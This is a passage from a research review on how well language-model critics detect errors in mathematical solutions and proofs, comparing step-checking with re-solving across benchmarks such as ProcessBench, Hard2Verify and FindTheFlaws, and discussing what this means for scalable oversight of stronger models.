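| Qwen3-4B | 79.7 | 90.2 | 73.1 | 81.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.8 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 87.0 |
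| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1 | 91.8 | 77.0 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 78.9 | 82.3 |

This is close to the experiment needed after the JudgeBench results, in which critics have the answer and only the amount of reasoning changes. Long reasoning still raised accuracy on whole solutions by 3 to 10 points, and it can't have done so by supplying a final answer, because the critics already had one. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Sonnet 4.5, it helped much more with whole solutions than with final answers. Some of the gain from reasoning therefore remains when critics don't need to re-solve the problem for its answer. How much of it remains is unclear, because Wang and colleagues didn't test the same critics without the reference.

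The critics were still poor at catching flawed derivations that reach the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, judged 45.9% of these solutions correctly, and Qwen3-8B judged 29.4% correctly. CompassVerifier judged 4.7% correctly, which is roughly what one would expect from a model built to compare final answers with a reference.

These low figures partly reflect how Wang and colleagues chose the solutions. They had GPT-OSS-120B judge each candidate eight times and kept only those on which its verdicts differed, so it could hardly have scored close to 100%. In the prompt, they also told critics to presume that a derivation was correct unless it contained a fundamental error, which probably made the critics more lenient.

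### Comparing intermediate results

A critic that re-solves the problem can compare intermediate results as well as the final answer. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) includes a solution in which the model got 26,047 for a number that should have been 25,913. The last step was to take the smaller of −69 and 88 times this number minus 96, so the answer was −69 despite the error. A critic that solved the problem by the same steps would have computed 25,913 and could notice the mismatch.

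But a clever solver would notice that the first quantity is positive and never calculate its exact value. The solver would then have nothing to compare with 26,047, so being good at solving the problem could make it worse at finding this error.

Comparing intermediate results also finds a flawed step only if that step contains a wrong result. Guo and colleagues' list of errors includes circular arguments and answers guessed from a few examples. If a solver tests n = 1, 2 and 3, spots a pattern and states the general formula without justifying it, every number may still match the critic's derivation. Missing justification also counts as an error in ProcessBench, so comparing numbers can't find all of its errors.

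A critic that compares a solution with its own can also reject a correct solution that uses a different method. Suppose the critic simplifies 16/64 by dividing the top and bottom by 16, while a second pupil halves both numbers four times, writing 8/32, 4/16, 2/8 and 1/4. Neither this pupil's working nor that of the pupil who struck out digits matches the critic's, so if the critic treats any mismatch as an error, it will reject both. To accept the halving and reject the striking out, it has to check whether each step is valid.

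One remedy, used in *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), is to have a model rewrite the reference solution to follow the student's structure and style, then look for the error by comparing the two. This should reduce false alarms, but the rewriting model must already work out where the student's solution stops being valid, which is most of the work of finding the error. The paper also notes that when critics write this corrected version from scratch, their success depends on how well they solve problems.

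False alarms are common. In *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering problems, a domain expert reviewed 15 steps that a critic model had objected to in solutions with correct answers, and confirmed only 7 as errors. The critic and an automatic arithmetic check together found 36% of the flawed steps in those solutions.

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether critics could identify the flawed solutions among those in ProcessBench with right answers. Many critics, including the ordinary model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, caught most of the flawed solutions but also rejected many sound ones, often over minor issues such as an unsimplified fraction. If the test includes all 1,700 solutions, a critic that rejected everything would be right 31% of the time.

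Checking steps one at a time seems to help. When Guo and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash, an ordinary model, do this instead of judging the whole solution at once, its F1 for detecting flawed solutions rose from 75.9 to 83.4. But about 60% of the solutions to their 146 problems with final answers were flawed, so a critic that rejected every solution would score about 75, almost as high as Gemini did when it judged whole solutions.

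### Naming the right step and understanding the mistake

A critic can object to the faulty step for the wrong reason and still get full credit on ProcessBench. For example, it might reject the pupil's first step on 16/64 because "the fraction should be halved first".

Tang and colleagues, who introduced the contrastive critic, found cases where it named the step that annotators had labelled but gave a wrong correction. In a handshake-counting problem, the critic misunderstood the mistake, and its correction gave 22 handshakes instead of 12. In another problem, it got the sum of a geometric series wrong.

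They therefore changed the ProcessBench scoring so that a critic also had to correct the solution. But they made localisation easier by accepting the step before or after the labelled one, because an error can often be attributed to either of two neighbouring steps. In one example, a solution found a wrong pattern in some remainders and then applied it, so either step could count as the error.

Scores fell most on the hardest problems. The table compares F1 under the original scoring and under the stricter one.

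| Source | o1-mini, original | o1-mini, stricter | Qwen2.5-72B, original | Qwen2.5-72B, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.2 | 88.0 | 76.2 | 68.9 |
| MATH | 88.9 | 81.1 | 61.8 | 50.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 87.2 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 25.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 82.4 | 38.6 | 52.2 | 20.0 |

The two sets of scores come from different groups, which probably used different prompts, but the 44-point drop on Omni-MATH is too large for that alone to explain. o1-mini may often have named the right step without understanding the mistake, or it may have understood many of the mistakes but been unable to solve the problems. We can't tell which from the stricter score, because a correction only counts if it leads to the right answer.

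Requiring a correction therefore rewards re-solving. QwQ-32B-Preview found the false cosine identity without solving the problem, but under the stricter rule it would have had to finish the problem to get credit. A critic that solves the problem and guesses which step is wrong gets more credit than before. In a nine-step solution, if errors are equally likely at every step, a random guess lands within one step of the error 31% of the time, compared with 11% for the exact step.

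A critic's correction is also the weakest evidence that it understood the error when the flawed solution already has the right final answer. A critic that misunderstands why striking out the sixes is wrong can still "correct" the solution to 1/4, because the pupil already gave that answer. That correction would pass a check that looks only at the final answer.

A fairer test of understanding would ask the critic to explain the error and compare its explanation with an expert's. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) does this, scoring the critic's verdict on a solution separately from whether it identified the same error as the expert. A critic that can check a step but not solve the problem can still do well. The critics tested include the reasoning-trained o3-mini. The test's weakness is that a person or model has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same error.

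### Training critics without step labels

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained two 14-billion-parameter models, the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the reasoning-trained R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, to judge whole solutions. The models also became better at locating errors. (These researchers are a different group from the one behind the stricter ProcessBench score.)

The researchers first fine-tuned the models on about 10,000 critiques. On problems from the 2025 AIME competition, this raised the ordinary critic's verdict accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6%. But the generator's accuracy after revising its solutions with the critiques rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The researchers say that the critics often reached right verdicts through superficial or flawed analysis. The 80.6% is also lower than the roughly 86% that a critic would have scored by rejecting every solution, because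 the generator solved only 14.4% of these problems.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning with two rewards:

- The critic gets 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The label depends only on whether the solution's final answer is right.
- If the critic rightly rejects a solution, the generator revises it eight times using the critique. The critic gets the share of these revisions that reach the right answer.

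They used only the verdict reward for the first 600 training steps, then added the revision reward with equal weight for the last 300. Neither reward depends on whether the critic correctly identifies the step with the error. The table gives the critics' average F1 on ProcessBench and average output length before and after reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | F1, untrained | F1, RefCritic | Output before | Output after |
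|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 49.7 | 68.0 | about 500 tokens | about 3,500 tokens |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.8 | 77.1 | about 3,000 tokens | about 8,000 tokens |

The ordinary model ended up close to the untrained reasoning model. The researchers used another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to extract the step each critique blamed, which may account for some of these points. They did the same for every critic, so the comparison is probably fair.

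The verdict reward favours re-solving because it treats a flawed solution with a right answer as correct, and so penalises a critic for catching the error. Suppose half of the solutions have right answers and 30% of those contain a wrong step, which is about the rate in ProcessBench. A perfect step checker would then get the verdict reward only 85% of the time, while a critic that solved every problem and compared answers would always get it.

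The revision reward could favour critics that explain the mistake or critics that re-solve the problem. Explaining the mistake clearly should help the generator fix it, but so would giving away a better method, which requires the critic to have solved the problem. The researchers tried to limit this by removing from the fine-tuning data critiques that leaked the solution. They also instructed critics in the prompt not to solve the problem or reveal the answer, though critics may not obey.

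Neither the longer output nor the scores show which route the critics took. A critic that missed every flawed solution with a right answer but was perfect on everything else would have an average F1 of 88.8 on ProcessBench, so even a score of 77.1 is possible without catching any of those solutions. The researchers would need to report accuracy on the 521 flawed solutions with right answers separately, before and after training. If the verdict reward had taught the critics to re-solve, their accuracy on these solutions should have improved less than on the other flawed solutions, or even fallen.

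Ding and colleagues trained a critic, starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with nearly the opposite incentive. All of their training solutions had correct final answers, and Qwen3-32B marked the first wrong step in the flawed ones. The critic got 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. When it correctly called a solution flawed, they also subtracted the distance between the step it named and the marked step, divided by the number of steps in the solution. For example, if it named step 7 of a nine-step solution and the marked step was step 4, they subtracted a third of a point.

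Critics get no extra reward for comparing final answers here, because the answers are always right, and a critic that accepted everything would misjudge every flawed solution. The trained critic still improved substantially on ProcessBench, where most flawed solutions end in wrong answers. So critics can get better at locating errors without being rewarded for comparing final answers, though this one may still have learned to compare its own intermediate results with the generator's.

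## Critiquing work beyond the critic's ability

Most of the experiments so far used problems that the critics could often solve. Scalable oversight also needs critics for problems that they can't solve, where they can find only the errors that they can detect by checking the solution's steps.

### Two views of a critic's reach

On one view, a critic can't reliably find errors in solutions to problems much harder than those it can solve. The hard part of a solution is often a single step, and judging that step takes about the same knowledge as writing it. Suppose a proof relies on the claim that no fifth power is the sum of four positive fifth powers. Euler conjectured this in the 18th century, and nobody refuted it until a computer search in 1966 found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone with a calculator can check this counterexample, but a critic would have to find it, which could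 be harder than writing the rest of the proof.

On the other view, a critic can still find local errors well past that point. For example, a critic can see, without knowing the problem, that going from x² = 5x to x = 5 loses the solution x = 0. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* describes a solution as a path, which leads to this view because the critic only has to check each step. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) similarly suggests that a model might catch its own mistakes because recognising an error is easier than avoiding it.

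The two views predict different misses.

| Error | If reach ends near solving ability | If local errors stay findable |
|---|---|---|
| A slip in a routine step, in a problem the critic can't solve | usually missed | usually found |
| A false claim that takes specialist knowledge or a clever counterexample to refute | missed | missed |
| A subtle gap, in a problem the critic solves easily | usually found | sometimes missed |

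Errors in specialist claims don't help to choose between the two views, because both predict that critics will miss them. Routine slips in hard problems are the best test.

### Olympiad proofs in early 2025

The first results on hard proofs supported the pessimistic view. Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, tested reasoning-trained models on 455 problems that countries had proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2009 and 2023. Former Olympiad medallists and people with doctoral training graded the solutions. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 3.8% of its solutions fully correct, and o1-mini solved none.

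The same models then acted as critics, judging whether solutions were correct without having to locate errors. Some were real solutions from a mathematics forum, and others were written by models and contained an obvious fallacy, such as proving a general claim from a few examples. In a second test, the critics saw one solution of each kind and had to pick the correct one. The figures are percentages.

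| Critic | Real solutions accepted | Fallacious solutions accepted | Correct choice from a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48 | 43 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 52 | 50 | 49 |
| o1 | 31 | 39 | 50 |
| o1-mini | 36 | 45 | 46 |
| o3-mini | 26 | 31 | 52 |

None of them did much better than chance, and the three OpenAI models accepted more fallacious solutions than real ones. Yet o1-mini had located 75% of the errors in ProcessBench's Omni-MATH solutions. Part of the difference may come from who wrote the solutions. Models wrote the fallacious ones, while the real ones came from people posting on a forum, who often skip steps that a model would spell out. A critic that objects to skipped steps would reject real solutions more often.

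Later results are much better. On the verdict task of a harder set of proofs from late 2025, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 90%, o4-mini 84% and o3 83%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74%, compared with 52.5% on the forum solutions, although the later test may have used a newer release of R1. Models had written all the solutions in the later test in the same format, so critics couldn't use writing style as a clue, or be misled by it, in the same way.

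### Hard2Verify

That later test comes from Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*. They collected 80 recent problems from ten Olympiad-level competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all reasoning at length, write step-by-step solutions. After they dropped badly formatted solutions, 200 remained, with 1,860 steps. Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees, spent over 500 hours labelling every step with access to the official solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked proper support or depended on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of the steps were right, but only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions had no wrong step.

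About 78% of the solutions are to open-ended problems, mostly proofs with no short final answer. Comparing final answers can't reveal errors in a proof, because every attempt ends with the statement to be proved.

One task was to name the first wrong step, scored with the same F1 metric as ProcessBench. The published averages are precise enough to calculate the two rates that make up each score, and they imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were fully correct.

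| Critic | Reasoning-trained? | F1 | Correct solutions accepted | First wrong step named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | yes | 69.7 | 79% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | yes | 60.6 | 79% | 49% |
| o3 | yes | 57.3 | 74% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 52.5 | 52% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 45.4 | 76% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | yes | 39.3 | 81% | 26% |
| Kimi K2 | no | 31.4 | 79% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 21.3 | 93% | 12% |
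| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 2.5 | 98% | 1% |

The gain from reasoning training evidently persists on problems this hard, even when there is no final answer to compare. At most 43 of the 200 solutions were to problems with a final answer, so at least 56 of the 99 errors GPT-5 located were in open-ended solutions. It must have found these by checking steps or by comparing its own derivation with the generator's.

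At least 23 of the 99 errors that GPT-5 located were in solutions to problems for which the benchmark has no correct solution by GPT-5. Claude wrote four of the 42 correct solutions, so at most 38 were GPT-5's. Each of those 38 problems has at most two flawed solutions, one from each of the other generators, so they account for at most 76 of the located errors. This doesn't prove that GPT-5 couldn't solve the other problems, because it had one attempt at each and the researchers may have dropped some correct attempts because of their format.

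Weak critics failed because they accepted nearly every solution. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but named the first wrong step in only 2 of the 158 flawed solutions here. Pandit and colleagues observe that critics rank roughly by their ability to solve very hard problems, and suggest that a critic may need some minimum solving ability. This is the strongest support in their data for the pessimistic view, but it is only another correlation across models.

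They also describe several critics as worse than random guessing because their F1 is below 50. That is too harsh for this task, because a guesser that accepts half of all solutions and otherwise names one of nine steps at random would get an F1 of about 10.

When critics labelled every step, GPT-OSS-120B's F1 rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 short attempts by the smaller GPT-OSS-20B barely improved its score. Pandit and colleagues think this is because a critic has to work through the steps in order, so many short attempts don't replace a long one. But a long chain of thought also gives a critic more room to re-solve the problem, so the gain could come from either checking the steps or re-solving.

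### Verifying more steps than one can generate

Pandit and colleagues then had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judge their own solutions. For each solution, they compared the share of steps the model got right when generating it with the share it labelled correctly as a critic. For all three models, the share labelled correctly was higher on all but a few problems. They conclude that verifying a solution tends to be easier than generating it, so critics may not need to be as powerful as the generators they check.

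The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the two shares measure different tasks. Writing a correct step in an Olympiad proof is hard, while a label is a choice between two options. Suppose a share *s* of the steps are right, and the critic accepts a share *A* of the right steps and rejects a share *R* of the wrong ones. Its share of correct labels is

*sA* + (1 − *s*)*R*.

A critic that accepts every step has *A* = 1 and *R* = 0, so its share is *s*, the same as the generator's. A critic can exceed that with little skill. If 58% of steps are right, a critic that accepts 97% of the right steps needs to reject only a little over 4% of the wrong ones to beat the generator. When most steps in a solution are wrong, judging each step by coin toss beats the generator on average.

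The strict labels make the critic's task easier still. Suppose the first error is in step 4 of ten and every later step depends on it, so the generator got 30% of the steps right. A critic that accepts the first seven steps and rejects the last three labels 60% of the steps correctly, which is twice the generator's score, even though it missed the error in step 4.

A model can pass this comparison and still be poor at finding errors. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled more of its own steps correctly than it had generated correctly, but over the whole benchmark it accepted more than half of the wrong steps and named the first wrong step in only a quarter of the flawed solutions.

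All three models also judged their own work, so the comparison did not test critics weaker than their generators. If anything, judging their own work made the task harder, since models tend to overlook their own mistakes.

Other results in *Hard2Verify* give mixed evidence on that question. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly failed to reject wrong steps written by the two stronger generators. But GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model, scored 70.9 at labelling steps, ahead of Claude's 60.4 and close to o3's 75.3. It is probably a weaker solver than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote most of the solutions. So a critic may well not need to match the generator, although the comparison of shares doesn't support that conclusion.

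### Smaller critics on Olympiad proofs

A better test compares strong and weak critics on the same proofs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge Olympiad proofs that models had written and experts had graded. Two were leading models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four were smaller open GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 models with 20 to 122 billion parameters. All six come from reasoning-trained families.

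Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Small critics accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the leading models, but the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. The small critics were also less consistent when judging the same proof three times.

Naik and colleagues read the cases in which critics accepted flawed proofs and found two common patterns. Sometimes the critic repeated the flawed argument almost word for word and approved it. In other cases it noticed a missing justification, made one up and accepted the proof. The second pattern suggests that better solving doesn't always make a better critic, because a critic has to be able to solve part of the problem to fill the gap.

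They then wondered whether small critics lacked the ability to find the errors or just didn't use it. They had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, search for prompts that would lead GPT-OSS-120B to the error in each of 140 flawed proofs. For 137 of the proofs, at least one of the 12 resulting prompts led it to the right error. One prompt made use of the bad habit by telling the critic to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial. With the same prompts, GPT-OSS-20B also found 137 errors and Qwen3.5-35B found 90, though only about 85% of these matched the annotated error.

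This looks like strong support for the view that errors stay findable, but several things inflate the figure:

- The strictest single prompt found 108 errors, and the critic got credit if any of the 12 succeeded. The agent had also refined the prompts on these same proofs.
- GPT-5 Mini had annotated the errors with the help of a correct proof, and GPT-OSS-120B decided whether its own objections matched them. Naik and colleagues checked 15 of the 140 annotations by hand.
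- The prompts raised many false alarms, up to 37% on correct proofs for a single prompt. If 12 prompts each objected wrongly to 20% of correct proofs, independently of one another, 93% of correct proofs would get at least one false objection.

To get usable verdicts, the study combined 12 judgements from eight prompts and accepted a proof only if at least eight judgements were favourable. Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one of the three sets rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, level with the leading models. The model evidently had the capacity to tell good proofs from bad, but this part of the study didn't check whether critics objected to the right step.

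Naik and colleagues also don't report how many of these problems the critics could solve. Small models usually solve far fewer Olympiad problems than leading ones, so a ten-point gap in judging suggests that small models can judge some work beyond their ability. But a small reasoning model may solve a good share of the problems in these sets, and judging those wouldn't be beyond its ability.

### Stronger work is harder to criticise

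Even a weak critic that can find errors may catch fewer of them when the generator is stronger. *Variation in Verification* found that critics rejected fewer wrong solutions as generators got stronger. *Hard2Verify* found the same pattern, since all three critics it compared in detail caught Claude's errors most easily.

Saunders and colleagues saw this in 2022 on a different task. They fine-tuned five ordinary OpenAI models, each more capable than the last, to write summaries on a given topic and to point out flaws in summaries. The critic had to state a flaw in words, and people judged whether the criticism was valid and helpful. The share of summaries in which people found no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest model to over 30% for the strongest. A given critic's comments were less helpful on stronger models' summaries, even among summaries in which people had found a flaw.

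But stronger models were also better critics, and their critiques improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticise. The best model criticised its own summaries more helpfully than the weakest model criticised its own. The trend was less clear on four artificial tasks such as addition and alphabetical sorting, and Saunders and colleagues say they have no strong reason to think it is a general law. For oversight, this means a critic as strong as the generator may keep up, while a fixed, weaker critic falls behind. Summaries are a favourable case because the critic can check them against the whole source text.

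The study also found that people can recognise errors they would have missed on their own. Writers planted flaws in some summaries to make them misleading and recorded what they had planted. Readers working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and those who saw the model's criticisms found it 45% of the time. The share of valid objections was about the same, 73% without help and 71% with it, so readers weren't just accepting whatever the model suggested.

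A smaller test gives the critic no chance to reason. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had ordinary models of up to 8 billion parameters read another model's answer, and measured how unlikely its words were under the critic's predictions, or how uncertain those predictions were. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, how well this signal identified wrong answers didn't depend on how much better the critic was than the generator. On trivia questions, stronger critics did better. The critic was the larger model in every unequal pair, so the study can't show how a weaker critic would do.

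Its results on grade-school maths show that a critic can fail to use its ability to solve a problem. Qwen2.5-7B solved 90% of these problems, so re-solving would have given it an AUC of about 0.95. It reached between 0.65 and 0.70 when it read smaller models' solutions without writing anything. Gorbett and Jana report that the critic does better when it produces its own answer and compares it with the given one, but that this takes much more compute.

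### Rejecting a solution without finding its error

A critic's verdict is less useful when nobody can solve the problem to check it, because people then need to know what is wrong with the solution. *FindTheFlaws* scores verdicts and explanations separately. For one of its five datasets, experts took science questions from GPQA-Diamond and wrote or revised solutions to argue for a wrong answer, with errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert. A Claude model judged whether each critic's description of the error matched the expert's. The figures are percentages.

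| Critic | Reasoning-trained? | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Error identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | yes | 55.5 | 95.8 | 61.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | optional | 58.1 | 92.1 | 65.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 37.7 | 95.8 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | no | 65.9 | 74.9 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 54.2 | 68.1 | 31.4 |

o3-mini rejected nearly all the flawed solutions, but in at least a third of them it didn't identify the error that the expert had recorded. It also rejected 44.5% of the correct solutions. A re-solver does both of these things when it gets the question wrong, though so does a critic that is simply quick to object.

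Over the whole set, o3-mini's verdicts were right only 5 percentage points more often than GPT-4o's (75.7% against 70.4%), but the share of errors it identified was 21 points higher. If o3-mini's advantage came mostly from having a better final answer to compare, we would expect its lead in verdicts to be at least as large as its lead in identifying errors.

To estimate how well a critic could do, the researchers gave a model both the correct and the flawed solution, labelled as such, and asked it for the first error. (The paper names this model as o3-mini in one place and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in another.) The model agreed with the experts 73.8% of the time on the science questions, while o3-mini without the correct solution agreed 61.8% of the time. On a set of university-level mathematics and science problems, the figures were 92.6% and 74.7%. Lacking the correct solution therefore accounts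 for about a third of o3-mini's misses on the first set and most of them on the second. These shares are probably too high, because knowing that the solution was flawed must also have helped.

Critics did worst when flawed reasoning led to a correct conclusion. In another dataset, they judged written explanations of whether a program works. o3-mini identified the flaw in 59.9% of a general set of bad explanations, but in only 23.6% of those that reached the correct verdict on the program for the wrong reason. Human programmers scored 59.6% and 26.4%, so at least part of the difficulty is that experts disagree about what counts as the flaw.

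Saunders and colleagues found a related gap between the flaws models detect and the flaws they can explain. They had each model choose the best of several summaries, either by its yes-or-no judgement of whether each summary had flaws or by the severity of the flaws in its written criticisms. Models picked better summaries with the yes-or-no judgements, and this advantage didn't shrink as models got stronger. Ordinary models apparently detected flaws that they couldn't put into words, and detecting a flaw without explaining it is little help to an overseer who has to be convinced.

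### Research proofs and manuscripts

Research mathematics is a natural source of work beyond a critic's ability. Chen and colleagues found that Sonnet did no better than chance when judging answers to research questions, but those answers were short, and full proofs give a critic more to check.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) collected 21 research-grade proofs that experts had definitively judged valid or invalid. A model that read each proof as a whole found the errors in 8 of the 10 invalid ones, though with so few proofs its true detection rate could be anywhere from under half to nearly all. The errors that critics missed were false specialist facts, stated inside a well-organised argument, which the model didn't know enough to doubt. A stricter agent that checked every step failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs because it didn't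 know conventions that specialists leave unstated.

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) explains that a single false claim in the middle of a proof can invalidate the whole argument while leaving every later step locally valid, which makes the error hard to see. A critic that checks whether each step follows from the last will pass the later steps, and it will catch the false claim only if it knows or can work out that the claim is false.

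The errors that people make in papers may be easier for critics to find. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested critics on 26 retracted mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs. A single model call found more than half of the errors, and Google's tool, which uses more reasoning on each paper, found nearly all. The result is impressive because the papers' authors, and sometimes reviewers, had missed these errors. But the set contains only flawed papers, and a critic that raises many objections has more chances to include the right one. The retractions may also have been in the critics' training data.

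False alarms on manuscripts can be very common. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three models whether published articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". GPT-OSS-120B said yes for over 90% of the articles in six of the journals, and Gemma 3 27B, an ordinary model, said yes for almost all of them. In a spot check, some of the claims were wrong, some pointed to trivial errors such as a missing decimal point, and some were plausible. Detection rates on retracted papers are therefore hard to interpret without the false alarm rate on sound papers.

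One remedy is to separate proposing possible errors from confirming them. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a system called OSVerify, in which one agent splits a proof into pieces and proposes possible errors, and another judges whether each proposed error is real, minor or substantial. The design assumes that errors are easier to confirm than to find. In support, the notes cite a finding by Tyen and colleagues that models could often fix a mistake once they knew where it was. But that finding concerns the locations of real errors, while a confirming agent mostly has to dismiss false ones, and a critic that can't follow a step may be no better at judging an objection to it.

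### Which errors critics miss

The errors missed in Olympiad proofs are more informative about the two views than the false specialist claims in research proofs. Pandit and colleagues examined errors that ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open reasoning model, had accepted. In one, the generator showed that an equation held at a single point and then treated it as holding everywhere. In another, the generator split a proof into cases and left one out.

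Neither error seems to require solving the problem. A careful reader could notice that one point isn't enough, or list the cases and find the gap. So the optimistic view may be right that critics are able to find such errors, but they still miss them. This fits Naik and colleagues' finding that more specific instructions recovered many errors a general prompt had missed. So a critic's failure on a hard problem isn't good evidence that the problem was beyond its ability.

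The graded solutions in *Hard2Verify* would allow a more direct test, because GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all attempted the same 80 problems and also served as critics. Researchers could compare how often GPT-5 identifies the first wrong step in the other two models' solutions on problems it solved and on problems it failed. Experts could sort the errors into routine slips, missing cases and false claims. If a critic's ability to find errors ends near its ability to solve problems, GPT-5 should catch routine slips much less often on the problems it failed. If critics can still find local errors in problems beyond their ability, its success rate on those slips should fall only slightly. Researchers would need several GPT-5 attempts at each problem to establish which ones it can't solve.
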